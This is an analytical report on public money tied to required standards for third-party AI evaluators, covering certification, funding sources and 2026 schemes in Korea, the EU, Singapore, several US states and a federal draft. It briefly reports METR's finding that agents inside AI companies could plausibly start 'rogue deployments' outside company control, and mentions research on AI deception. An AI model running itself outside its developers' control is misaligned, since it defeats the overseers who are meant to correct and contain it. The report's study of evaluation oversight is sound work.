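# Public Money Tied to a Required Standard: Effects on Vendors and on Third-Party AI Evaluators

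## Who evaluates AI systems, who pays, and the argument to be tested

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system, or the auditing of its developer, by an outside organisation. Evaluators range from small research nonprofits to certification companies that also audit factories and hospitals. Governments have begun to fund and buy these evaluations, and in some cases to require them. They often attach a condition that a product or firm must meet a named set of written criteria, called a required standard, or that an evaluator must test against it. Tied support is public money or public purchasing that goes only to those who meet the standard or test against it.

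Governments were tying public money to required standards long before AI. They have subsidised home insulation only where the work met a specification, and electronic health records only where the software was certified. Critics argue that the condition itself does harm, because vendors (the firms that sell into a scheme, whether AI developers or evaluators) learn to meet the criteria and do no more, and evaluators learn to satisfy whoever controls the money. Few of the AI schemes have run long enough to have a record, so most of the evidence on whether the critics are right comes from the older schemes and economic theory.

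### What an outside evaluator does

In a capability test, the evaluator gives a model tasks and scores the results to learn what the model can do. METR, a US nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, is best known for this kind of work. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* explains METR's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which an agent will succeed with a given probability. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a system do something its developer meant to prevent, such as helping to build a weapon. An audit of safety practices examines the company rather than the model, including things like how the developer monitors the agents it runs on its own computers.

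METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) belongs to that last kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information, and METR judged that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (agents running outside the company's control), though not ones that would hold up well against security measures. METR thanked the four companies for allowing more editorial independence than outside evaluators had in previous engagements.

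Work like this depends on access, which developers control. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI deception, argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model cannot catch faults that arise earlier in development, and that outside evaluators therefore need the same access as employees. If that is right, good evaluators will have to work more closely with the companies they judge, and will need those companies' goodwill. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, adds that developers can promote the results that suit them by choosing which evaluators get access and which findings to feature in a system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks).

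The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, gives three purposes for outside evaluators in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They can confirm a developer's safety claims, add methods independent of the developer's own, and bring in expertise that the developer lacks. A hired consultant could do the third job well, but the first two need someone who can disagree with the client.

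Any claim that an evaluator is independent should define independence and name the party the evaluator is independent from. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, treat an evaluation as independent when evaluators can choose methods, interpret results and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and model access. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and have enough continuity to keep going. An evaluator can meet one condition and fail another. For example, in a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built test tasks on fraud and phishing, but Adan and colleagues found no record that they ran the models themselves; Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Across twelve African evaluation projects, those that designed their own tests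 without controlling the resources never reached more than partial independence.

### From standard to certificate to buyer

AI auditing has a more formal structure, borrowed from older industries. The usual example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. ISO intends it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products. A firm that adopts it must run an "AI management system", with an AI policy backed by leadership, a risk assessment, an assessment of how its systems may affect people, and a cycle of review and improvement.

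Getting from that text to a sale involves four parties. The standards bodies write the criteria. An accreditation body, usually one per country, then approves certifiers as competent and impartial. The *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* page of UKAS, the British accreditation body, lists the two standards UKAS applies to certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers everyone who certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. The certifier audits the firm and issues a certificate, typically valid for three years with a surveillance audit each year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Finally, a buyer, investor or regulator relies on the certificate.

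Schellman Compliance, a certifier accredited by the American body ANAB, audited the management system of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and certified it in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). ISO (2025) published the AI-specific rules for certifiers only that July, so some early certificates, including Anthropic's, predate them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gained its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

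According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 certification attests that a firm has a documented, audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The standard also doesn't define an unacceptable risk. That definition comes from the context, a contract or the law.

Other services on the same market assess different things. BSI, the United Kingdom's national standards body and also a commercial certifier, launched three more AI schemes in October 2026. One covers biometric systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, another measures how well a finished chatbot or search tool performs, and the third examines risk management for a single product. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, a performance test, a voluntary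 certificate and a conformity assessment required by law are not interchangeable. For instance, until BSI is officially designated to carry out the legal assessment, its biometric scheme only helps firms prepare for it.

Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) spells out how a buyer ties its spending to an assessment. A company that supplies Microsoft with AI systems must either hire an independent assessor to check it against the AI section of Microsoft's data protection requirements or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The supplier chooses and pays the assessor. The assessor's letter must be "unqualified", meaning it contains no reservations, and the supplier has to fix every failing before submitting it. A new supplier cannot start work until it has met the requirement. An existing supplier has 90 days, during which its current approvals still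 apply. If it misses the deadline, its status changes to Red and Microsoft will not process new orders that fall under the scheme.

So Microsoft never receives an unfavorable letter. This could be a good sign, since suppliers have to fix what the assessor finds. But the supplier chooses the assessor, and an assessor who finds many problems can delay the supplier's sales. Microsoft is a private buyer, so its scheme is not tied support, but a government that wrote the same clause into its tenders would be offering tied support.

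The supply of certifiers is growing, so a vendor seeking a certificate can choose among several. UKAS named seven certifiers in the first tranche of its ISO/IEC 42001 pilot and had 12 more applicants. It has since finished the pilot and kept applications open. In March 2026, BSI became the first certifier accredited by all three of the American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies (BSI, 2026).

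### Where evaluators' income comes from

Evaluators' income comes from developers, philanthropy, government, and fees paid by other commercial customers. Most of the well-known evaluators draw on more than one of these sources.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows the trouble with developers' money. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, built it with funding from OpenAI. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's role until 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, and that OpenAI could see many of the problems and solutions. A contractor writing as "Meemi" objected that people who worked on the benchmark should have known about the funding. Outsiders reading scores before that date had no way to weigh the possibility that the benchmark favored OpenAI, though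 none of this proves that it did.

Epoch AI now publishes its income in *Our funding*, which lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025 and an audit of the FrontierMath data for OpenAI in 2026. Epoch promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It aims to charge at least what industry consultants would, so that it does not subsidise its clients, and considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it takes on a project. It also holds some semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio, a link to the industry that would not appear in a list of grants and contracts.

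Developers sometimes support evaluators with free model access instead of money. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them. Elizabeth Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, named free model access among the conflicting incentives at METR, the organisation she founded. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but credits from a developer or cloud provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. METR has tightened its rules on cash. Barnes described it as open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, within limits, but METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

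Nonprofit evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy. METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026, according to AI Engineer. According to Epoch's published list, Coefficient Giving, the large American funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch about $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026. All other donations with a stated amount total about $2.2 million, so one donor supplied roughly 96% of the listed sums. The list omits gifts under $70,000 and gives no amounts for client fees. Coefficient Giving does not sell AI models, which removes one obvious conflict of interest, but Epoch still depends on one donor.

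*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes evaluations developed by governments alone, by governments with contractors, by third parties with government grants, and by AI companies. The nonprofits receive public money through the middle two, contracts and grants. The UK's AI Security Institute is among METR's funders, and the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, pays METR for technical help on loss-of-control risks. Epoch has consulted for the same office and for the British government. As METR and Epoch describe them, none of these payments depends on a required standard, so they count as untied public money.

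Commercial customers were the certifiers' first source of income and have recently become one for the research groups. Buyers, investors and insurers increasingly want outside evidence about AI products, Biometric Update reports. Its figure that 67% of business leaders would trust AI tools more after external validation comes through BSI, which sells such validation. Apollo Research (2026) cited growing demand when it changed from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, in January 2026. It raised money from investors and set up a product arm to build tools that monitor AI agents. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and research, and two board seats (one still to be created) are for directors independent of the company and its funders. Apollo wants companies at the frontier of AI agents as its first customers, which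 is awkward because it also evaluates frontier companies' models.

### The 2026 funding map

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, is the broadest attempt to look beyond these individual cases to the whole field. It listed every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models and matched each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran about 353 of the 519 evaluations (68%) internally, leaving about 166 for everyone else. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some of them took money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

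Funding for the outside evaluators came repeatedly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Funding in a small field will look concentrated even if funders choose evaluators at random, so the researchers compared the observed pattern with random allocation. The actual concentration was significantly greater.

The map's first limit, which its researchers acknowledge, is that they could see only what evaluators and funders disclose, and disclosure is poor. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average score for reporting how the evaluator was chosen and paid was 0.15. Three reports, all by developers, scored 1 and the other 17 scored 0, including every report in the sample from Apollo Research, METR and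 the government safety institutes. The scores measure reporting, not how well the tests were run. A funding map drawn from public statements in early December 2024 would have missed OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath.

System cards are also the developers' own documents, so the map omits any outside evaluation that no developer cites. Many such evaluations exist. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* drew on 186 developer release reports and 248 third-party sources on questions like bias, privacy and environmental impact, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. The 68% is therefore a share of the evaluations that developers chose to publish, and a poor guide to the share of all testing.

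A third caution is that a line on the map from a funder to an evaluator shows that a payment was made, but not its size, its conditions or its effect on any finding. Counting evaluations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a months-long investigation. The map is good evidence that evaluators depend on few funding sources, but it does not show whether that dependence has biased their results.

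### The argument in four premises

A government could add tied support to this field by paying developers who hold a certificate, buying only from them, or funding evaluators who test against a chosen standard. The argument against doing so has four premises.

1. **Vendors aim at the condition, not at its purpose.** The government wants safer AI and pays for something it can check, such as an audited management system. A firm that wants the payment has reason to produce the thing checked, at the lowest cost, whether or not its AI gets safer.

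2. **A certificate that releases money is bought for the money, so the evaluator has less reason to be accurate.** In an ordinary market a certificate is worth something because buyers believe it, and a certifier who passes everyone will lose their trust. Imagine instead a £100,000 grant for any firm with a certificate. The lax certifier's certificate now brings in the same £100,000 as the strict one's, and the lax certifier is easier to deal with.

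3. **Evaluators shade findings to suit whoever pays them or owns the standard.** The payer may be the vendor, as under Microsoft's rules, or a government that would like its programme to look successful. The owner of the standard has an interest too. An evaluator who makes a living from tests against a standard will not be eager to publish evidence that the standard misses important faults.

4. **Tied money attracts firms skilled at winning it and steers what evaluators study.** Writing a good bid and finding a hidden flaw in a model are different skills. If public money pays for management-system audits, people who might have worked on deceptive behaviour in AI agents have a reason to audit management systems.

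From these the critics conclude that tied support lowers the quality and the independence of AI evaluators.

The argument does not need all of its premises. The first concerns vendors and, on its own, implies nothing about evaluators, since a firm could chase the subsidy while an honest auditor turned the firm away. Combined with the second, it implies a danger to evaluators, because a vendor who cares only about the payment will also want an undemanding evaluator, and can find one where vendors choose their evaluators. The second premise concerns quality. Only the third directly concerns independence, and it holds with or without a required standard, since any payer can apply pressure. A required standard adds another party for evaluators to please. The fourth could be true even if every evaluator were scrupulous, because it concerns who enters the field and which questions they take up.

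Each can also fail for a different reason. The first is much weaker if the criteria track safety closely, because trying to meet them then means trying to make systems safe. The second is weaker if vendors want to learn about their faults, or if private buyers and insurers keep checking which certifiers are good. The third depends on whether a payer can punish an unwelcome finding, and the fourth on how the payer picks winners.

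### Compared with what

The word "lowers" in the conclusion needs a baseline, which could be evaluation that developers pay for, evaluation funded by public money not tied to a required standard, or no outside evaluation.

Whether tied public money improves evaluation depends on what it is compared with, as a made-up example shows. Take evaluator quality to be the chance that an evaluator finds a real fault times the chance that it reports a fault it has found, and suppose a set of AI products has 100 serious faults. An evaluator paid by the developers searches widely and finds 80, but reports only 40. An evaluator paid with tied public money searches mainly where the standard directs, finds 60 and reports 50. An evaluator with an untied public grant finds 80 and reports 72. With these numbers, tied money does better than developer payment but much worse than the untied grant, so a defender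 of the scheme could correctly cite the first comparison and a critic the second.

Some tied support goes straight to evaluators and can replace payment from developers. This may make evaluators more independent of developers, but it also makes them dependent on the government. Other tied support goes to the vendor, who then hires an evaluator as before, so the developer is still the client. In that case, the public money only gives the developer more to lose from a bad result.

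The critics' case is strongest when tied money is compared with untied public money, and the METR and Epoch contracts suggest that untied public money exists. But a government that will pay for a certificate may be unwilling to give the same sum without conditions, in which case an untied grant is not a realistic alternative. An untied funder can also pressure an evaluator by declining to renew.

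Tied support looks better than no outside evaluation almost by definition, since without outside evaluation there are only the developer's internal tests. It could still be worse if the evaluation would have happened without the subsidy, because the public would then have paid for something it was going to get anyway. It could also be worse if the certificate is so weak that buyers who trust it take less care than they would with no certificate.

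## Forms of tied support, and the AI schemes that use them

Governments can tie support to a required standard in several ways, and the critics' four premises apply much more strongly to some than to others. How strongly they apply depends mostly on who receives the money, who chooses the evaluator, who writes the standard, and what a vendor loses by failing.

Governments can give grants to evaluators, give vouchers to firms that buy evaluation, favour qualifying firms in their own purchasing, make the standard a condition of selling at all, or offer a legal benefit such as an easier defence in court. Public money changes hands only in the first three. A market-access rule or a legal benefit costs the treasury very little, so neither is tied support in the strict sense. Both still belong in the comparison because something valuable depends on the certificate, which is enough to satisfy the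 critics' second premise. Most of the American evaluator laws of 2026 are of these two kinds.

### Grants and vouchers

With a grant, the government pays the evaluator and so chooses it. A vendor whose model does badly in the tests loses no public money, because it was not receiving any. Any pressure falls on the evaluator, which will want another grant. The European AI Office's payments to METR resemble such a grant but are not tied to a required standard. They would become tied support if METR could spend them only on tests against a standard the Office had named.

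A voucher gives the vendor public money towards an audit by an evaluator the vendor chooses. Its effect depends heavily on when the voucher pays out. Suppose an audit costs £20,000 and the voucher is worth £15,000. If the voucher pays for any completed audit, the vendor pays £5,000 whatever the auditor finds. If it pays only when the auditor issues a certificate, a vendor that fails pays the full £20,000. The second voucher costs the government no more than the first, but it makes failing £15,000 more expensive for the vendor, which chooses its own auditor. Both count as tied support, because the definition covers money for testing against a standard as well as money for meeting one.

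Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026, lets the science minister fund research, equipment and training for organisations that verify or certify AI, and give financial help to smaller firms that want a certificate. Firms that offer "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or lending, must make an effort to obtain verification in advance, but the article does not require them to obtain it. The article also does not name a single standard, so how tightly the money is tied depends on the rules the ministry writes under it.

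The European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities are closer to plain subsidy. Firms can try AI products in realistic settings at four networks of test sites, which cover farming and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities. The European Commission and member states share the cost of more than €220 million over five years, and small firms pay reduced prices. A firm cannot use the discount with an outside evaluator of its choice. The facilities can help a firm prepare for the EU's AI Act, but it does not have to comply with the Act or pass any assessment to get the subsidy.

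Singapore has mostly offered help in kind. Its digital regulator launched AI Verify in 2022, a testing framework with free software that companies can run on their own systems. In 2025 a follow-up pilot matched companies that had deployed generative AI with specialist testing firms. The state owns the framework, but AI Verify sets no pass mark, so a poor result costs a company nothing officially. That removes much of the reason to look for a soft tester, and also much of the reason for a buyer to care that the company took part. (Britain has its own roadmap and fund for evaluators, which make more sense alongside industrial policy.)

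### Public purchasing

In procurement, the buyer pays the vendor for a product and either writes the standard or adopts someone else's. A vendor that fails to meet the standard loses the contract. A government can make the standard a hard condition, so that only vendors who meet it may bid, or a preference, which matters only when bids are otherwise close. Korea's law uses a preference, under which a public body that wants to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have been verified or certified. Article 35 gives a similar preference to products whose developers have assessed their effect on people's basic rights.

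California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 in March 2026. The order gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new vendor certifications for state contracts, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's briefing *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). Vendors would have to "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content (such as child sexual abuse material), harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and liberties, according to *Executive Order N-5-26* by the law firm Akin.

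The word "certification" is misleading here because vendors attest to their own policies. The order as these firms describe it has no outside evaluator. The first premise could still apply, since a vendor might write an excellent policy and change little else, but the other three apply only where there is an outside evaluator. The state could change that by asking for outside evidence later.

US federal purchasing has a similar gap. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" told agencies to require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in their contracts for large language models. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking those terms must also pay the cost of removing the system. The penalty is stiff, but the standard is fairly vague, and the agency itself judges whether the vendor has met it. FedRAMP, the federal approval scheme for cloud services, does use outside assessors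 and is old enough to have a record.

### Permission to sell

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk AI system can be put on the market. Under the act as adopted in 2024, developers do this themselves for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring and exam marking. The main exception is biometric systems, whose developers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the official European standards. Otherwise, they need a notified body, which is an evaluator approved by a national authority.

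Meeting the standard can therefore excuse a vendor here from hiring an evaluator at all. A vendor that does need one may pick any notified body and pays the fee itself, except that a public authority assesses systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities. A vendor that fails cannot lawfully sell the system in the EU, and it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover if it does. Notified bodies face fines on the same scale for breaking their own obligations.

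Illinois has gone furthest among American states. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The state gives no money to anyone, and it may charge its own administrative costs to the large developers, divided among them.

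The Illinois act requires a developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The act lists the topics the framework must address, such as the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, but the developer chooses the thresholds. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the audit checks compliance with this part of the law. The auditor is therefore largely checking the developer against its own document, so a developer that promised more would face a harder audit.

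Developers also choose and pay the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate version from May, lets them pay for the audit but bars any payment that depends on its result, and forbids the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other. Banning payment by result rules out the crudest way to buy a favorable verdict, but the developer can still give the next year's contract to someone else without stating a reason.

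The developer redacts the report before the public sees it. DLA Piper notes that the enacted law gives state bodies no explicit right to the unredacted version. Readers therefore have to trust the developer's judgement about which findings are trade secrets or security risks, although the developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. An unfavourable audit may hurt more than the penalty, because the developer has to publish it and because a finding that it ignored its own framework is also evidence that it broke the law. A developer could therefore reasonably want a lenient auditor even though no subsidy is at stake.

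California applies an access rule to the evaluators. AB 1405, which Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up a state registry for them. From January 2029, nobody in the state may sell a "covered" audit (one that checks the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law) without registering. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the independence rules. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. They must also keep their reports for at least ten years. The state provides no money, so the reward for meeting these rules is being allowed to keep selling covered audits.

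### Section 112 of the federal draft

The most detailed American plan, the Great American AI Act, is still only a bipartisan discussion draft. Rep. Obernolte's office (2026) published a version dated 2 June. Section 112 would require large frontier developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private evaluator with a federal licence. The first engagement would have to begin within a year of enactment, with audits every six months after that.

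An evaluator applying for a licence would submit a plan to the Director, the head of a federal AI centre, setting out its benchmarks, metrics and audit methods and how it would keep them up to date. The Director could grant the licence only after finding that the evaluator is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to secure acceptable protection against catastrophic risks. Each evaluator would therefore write its own detailed standard, and the government would approve it. An important difference from Illinois is that the IVO would judge whether the developer's framework is good enough, as well as whether the developer follows it.

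The draft contains no subsidy and no clause on who pays for the audit. The developer would presumably pay, since it must "retain" the IVO. The IVO would pay the Director application and renewal fees, set high enough to cover the scheme's running costs. The draft leaves conflicts of interest to regulations, which would have to cover reporting of the IVO's funding and revenue. The Director would have some trouble defining independence from an industry that pays the IVO. A workable rule might cap the share of an IVO's income that comes from any one developer, but the draft has no such cap.

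The draft lists seven findings that would require the Director to revoke a licence. Three of them touch directly on the critics' case:

- The IVO has lost its independence from the AI industry through a material change, such as a new owner.
- Models that the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable protection.
- New technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete.

The last clause is unusual, and it answers the common objection that required standards lock in the tests available when they were written. An evaluator that relied on a test that no longer worked could lose its licence. It is less clear whether a Director would use this power. If only two or three IVOs had licences, revoking one would leave its clients without a lawful auditor, and the remaining firms might be too busy to take them on. The draft also gives an IVO no obvious reason to report that its own methods are out of date.

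Other provisions push the evaluator to be candid. Developers would have to give it unredacted material, and its report would have to describe any limits on its access. If it came to believe that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to tell the Director within seven days. The Director could also order an extra audit to check whether someone else gets the same result. This power may be the most useful of the three, because it would let the government catch a lax IVO before a disaster happens.

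The draft would also make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not, as a matter of law, have committed it. Organisations may be unwilling to audit frontier models without this protection, since they might owe damages for a pandemic. But immunity removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to do more than the rules require, and it makes the licence itself a reward for satisfying the Director.

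Developers would face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that went 30 days without hiring an IVO could owe $30 million. Section 112 attaches these fines to failures such as not hiring an IVO, refusing access or misleading the Director, but not to a poor audit finding. The audit reports would be exempt from federal freedom-of-information requests, so officials would see a bad finding but customers might not.

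The whole section would lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Because the first engagement would come a year after enactment, audits would be required for only about two years, which is a short time to build a business or a reputation. Another section would bar states from specifically regulating the development of AI models, though not what happens after deployment, and could displace at least part of the Illinois law.

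### Help in court

A state can also encourage evaluation by letting companies use it to defend themselves in lawsuits. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the texts of that California bill, shows that an early draft would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved private body had certified its model at the time of the injury. The plaintiff would have had to prove otherwise. A later draft dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs).

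Amendments of 24 August also removed the commission and the plan for the state to write minimum and advanced safety standards. BSA, a software industry association that objects to third-party audits, welcomed the changes. Newsom signed the much lighter bill on 9 September. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, a state agency will designate IVOs that show expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying ways to measure them. No developer has to hire one. An IVO may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

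The only remaining benefit applies if someone sues over harm from an AI system. The fact that an audit "has been performed" to a standard identified under the law is then "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq describes the exact meaning as unclear, but interprets it as a hint that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Taken literally, the wording covers whether an audit took place, not whether the company passed. A company might therefore get some credit for an audit it failed, though the plaintiff could presumably use the same audit to argue that the company knew about the fault.

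The state must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria and should, as far as practicable, accept audits that firms have already had done for similar purposes. According to Mondaq, this could include work under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. If so, a certificate of a firm's procedures might influence court cases about what its product did.

In an executive order of 18 September, Newsom told the agency to publish its IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, well before the law's deadline. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies and having them verify the companies' safety frameworks. Mondaq gives two different deadlines for the auditor registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

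Connecticut's legislature passed a similar pilot. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) takes effect in October 2027 and lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs. The statute sets only broad aims, such as preventing injury and privacy harms. Each applicant proposes which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable, and how to measure it. Fathom, a philanthropically funded nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, describes the state as setting the safety goals while the IVOs work out technical criteria, but under the statute the applicants also propose the acceptable level of risk.

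The second premise could easily apply here, because five evaluators could offer five definitions of acceptable risk, and a vendor choosing among them would be choosing its own standard. To guard against this, the department can refuse an application. It can also suspend or revoke approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to check for and that harm exposes a material weakness in the IVO's methods. Refusal depends on the department knowing enough about AI to spot a weak target, and suspension or revocation is possible only after the harm has occurred.

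Connecticut's reward for verification is narrow. A company may use its verification as evidence only in a private lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, and only for the specific harm the IVO checked. The verification creates no presumption in the company's favour and does not help it against the state's attorney general. The company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO, or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

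Because of these limits, a verification that covers only privacy has no use in the lawsuits where the act admits such evidence, even though the pilot is meant to cover privacy harms too. An IVO that specialised in privacy could offer its customers little beyond a public seal. If companies want verification for protection in court, evaluators have a reason to concentrate on injury and property damage. This is an example of the fourth premise, though no public grant is involved.

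Connecticut must pay for administering the pilot from "available appropriations", so the department could have to supervise five evaluators on a small budget. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after the section takes effect, although the pilot runs until March 2031. Few lawsuits over a verified model are likely to have finished by the 2028 deadline.

Virginia has ordered a study but has not created a scheme. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) gave a joint technology commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether an IVO framework is feasible, including whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what a framework would cost and whether the state could run a licensing system. In October, Delegate Cliff Hayes, who chairs the joint technology committee, promised AI regulation in the 2027 session. In Radio IQ's *Delegate*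 (2026), he named chatbots, children's online safety and privacy as topics, but not IVOs. Legislative researchers also warned, according to the same report, that the office that drafts Virginia's laws has limited expertise in technology law.

California, Connecticut and the federal draft all leave much of the standard to the evaluators, partly because there is no agreed standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that there is little agreement about the key risks and that evaluations often don't reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Leaving the standard to evaluators avoids locking in a bad test, but the state then has to judge each evaluator's method on its merits, which is harder than checking whether the evaluator followed a published text.

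### Where the definition stops

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards.

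The accord is not tied support, because it offers no money, contract or legal benefit, and the standards did not exist when the companies signed. Trump called it "morally binding", but Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it carries no legal weight. A signatory that skipped its audit would face embarrassment at most. Some signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to outside evaluators, so it is unclear how much auditing the accord would add.

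The accord could still matter to evaluators, because a public promise by the largest developers creates customers, and an evaluator that wants their business has the same reason to please them as it would under a subsidy. Government approval may matter as well. Eastland writes that officials had been wary of many safety reviewers because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The accord would become closer to tied support if agencies bought only from signatories, or if Congress wrote the four layers into law with a named standard. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord's text allows that codifying the steps "may make sense" over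 time.

A legal duty to buy an audit, such as the one in Illinois, is harder to classify. California has passed one too. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* notes that SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits. These laws have a required text and a penalty, and they send money to evaluators, but the money is all private. Counting them as tied support would stretch the term to cover most regulation, including the ordinary financial audits that listed companies must buy.

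Leaving them out makes the critics' case harder to prove, though. Under a duty to buy, the vendor still picks the evaluator and wants a clean result, so the second and third premises can hold without any public money. If evaluators in Illinois turn out to be lenient, that will be evidence against letting audited firms choose their auditors, and a subsidy for certificates would add to an existing problem. To show that the tie itself does harm, critics need cases where the public reward made evaluators worse than they were when vendors simply paid for audits.

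In the table below, the "payer" is whoever pays for the outside evaluation, which is often a different party from whoever provides the reward.

| Scheme | Form of tie | Payer | Who chooses the evaluator | Owner of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, AI Basic Act | Help with certification costs; preference in public purchasing | Vendor, with possible state help for smaller firms | Vendor | Left open by the act |
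| EU, notified bodies | Market access | Vendor | Vendor; a public authority for police, immigration and asylum systems | EU lawmakers and European standards bodies |
| EU, Testing and Experimentation Facilities | Subsidised testing, with no standard to meet | Commission, member states and vendor | Vendor, among the funded facilities | None required |
| Singapore, AI Verify | Free testing tools, no pass mark | Vendor, for its own testing | Vendor | Singapore's government |
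| US federal contracts for language models | Procurement condition | No outside evaluator | Nobody | Federal government |
| California, order N-5-26 | Procurement condition, in preparation | No outside evaluator in the plan | Nobody | State government |
| California, AB 1405 | Market access for auditors | Audited firm | Audited firm, among registered auditors | State law, drawing on existing audit standards |
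| California, SB 813 | Legal benefit | Vendor | Vendor | IVOs propose methods; the state sets criteria for IVOs |
| Connecticut pilot | Legal benefit | Not specified; presumably vendor | Vendor, among up to five IVOs | Each IVO, with state approval |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Legal duty, no public money | Developer | Developer | State sets the topics; developer writes the framework |
| Federal draft, section 112 | Legal duty; immunity for licensed IVOs | Not specified; presumably developer | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Each IVO, with the Director's approval |
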